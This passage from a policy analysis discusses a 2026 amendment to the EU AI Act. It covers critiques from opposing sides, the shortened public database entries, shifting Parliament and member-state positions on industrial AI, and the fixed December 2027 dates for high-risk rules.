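Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. Raposo thinks that the original Act emphasised fundamental rights too much at the expense of innovation, and that the amendment failed to correct this. In Raposo's view, the delay merely "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain" because it does not fix the design. The same standards are supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, and too few notified bodies can assess products under several laws at once.

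Raposo also doubts that complicated rules protect people well, since large companies can afford lawyers to handle them and small ones cannot. The Good Lobby (2026) suggests that the amendment may have made matters more complicated. So Raposo and the rights groups agree that the EU should have focused on making the Act workable, though the groups want stronger enforcement and Raposo wants lighter demands.

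Neither explanation is sufficient alone. Jean-Monnet-Saar finds both in the Commission's working document, which combines a political story about the need for less regulation with specific problems that companies had raised in workshops. The standards are late, which is a good reason to delay the high-risk rules but not to shorten the entries in a public database. In shortening them, the legislators chose lower costs for companies over information for the public. But they also rejected the Commission's plan to abolish those entries and added a ban that protects people's privacy. This looks more like a shift towards lighter regulation than an abandonment of the original aims.

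Parliament and the member states also swapped positions. In 2023, Parliament had asked for more protection than the member states would accept. In April 2026, the member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, which put them in conflict with Parliament, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter's Trilogue Breakdown* reports that the centre-right EPP group and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pressed to weaken the rules, while Merz's Social Democratic coalition partners opposed the change. The final deal on machinery gave supporters of weaker rules part of what they wanted. The EU's apparent priorities may therefore depend on which parties hold the majority when a text is negotiated.

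The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and guidance were available, or by a set date at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the rules for hiring and credit software are due to apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished. If the legislators postpone the rules again after the standards are ready, they will no longer be able to give missing standards as the reason.
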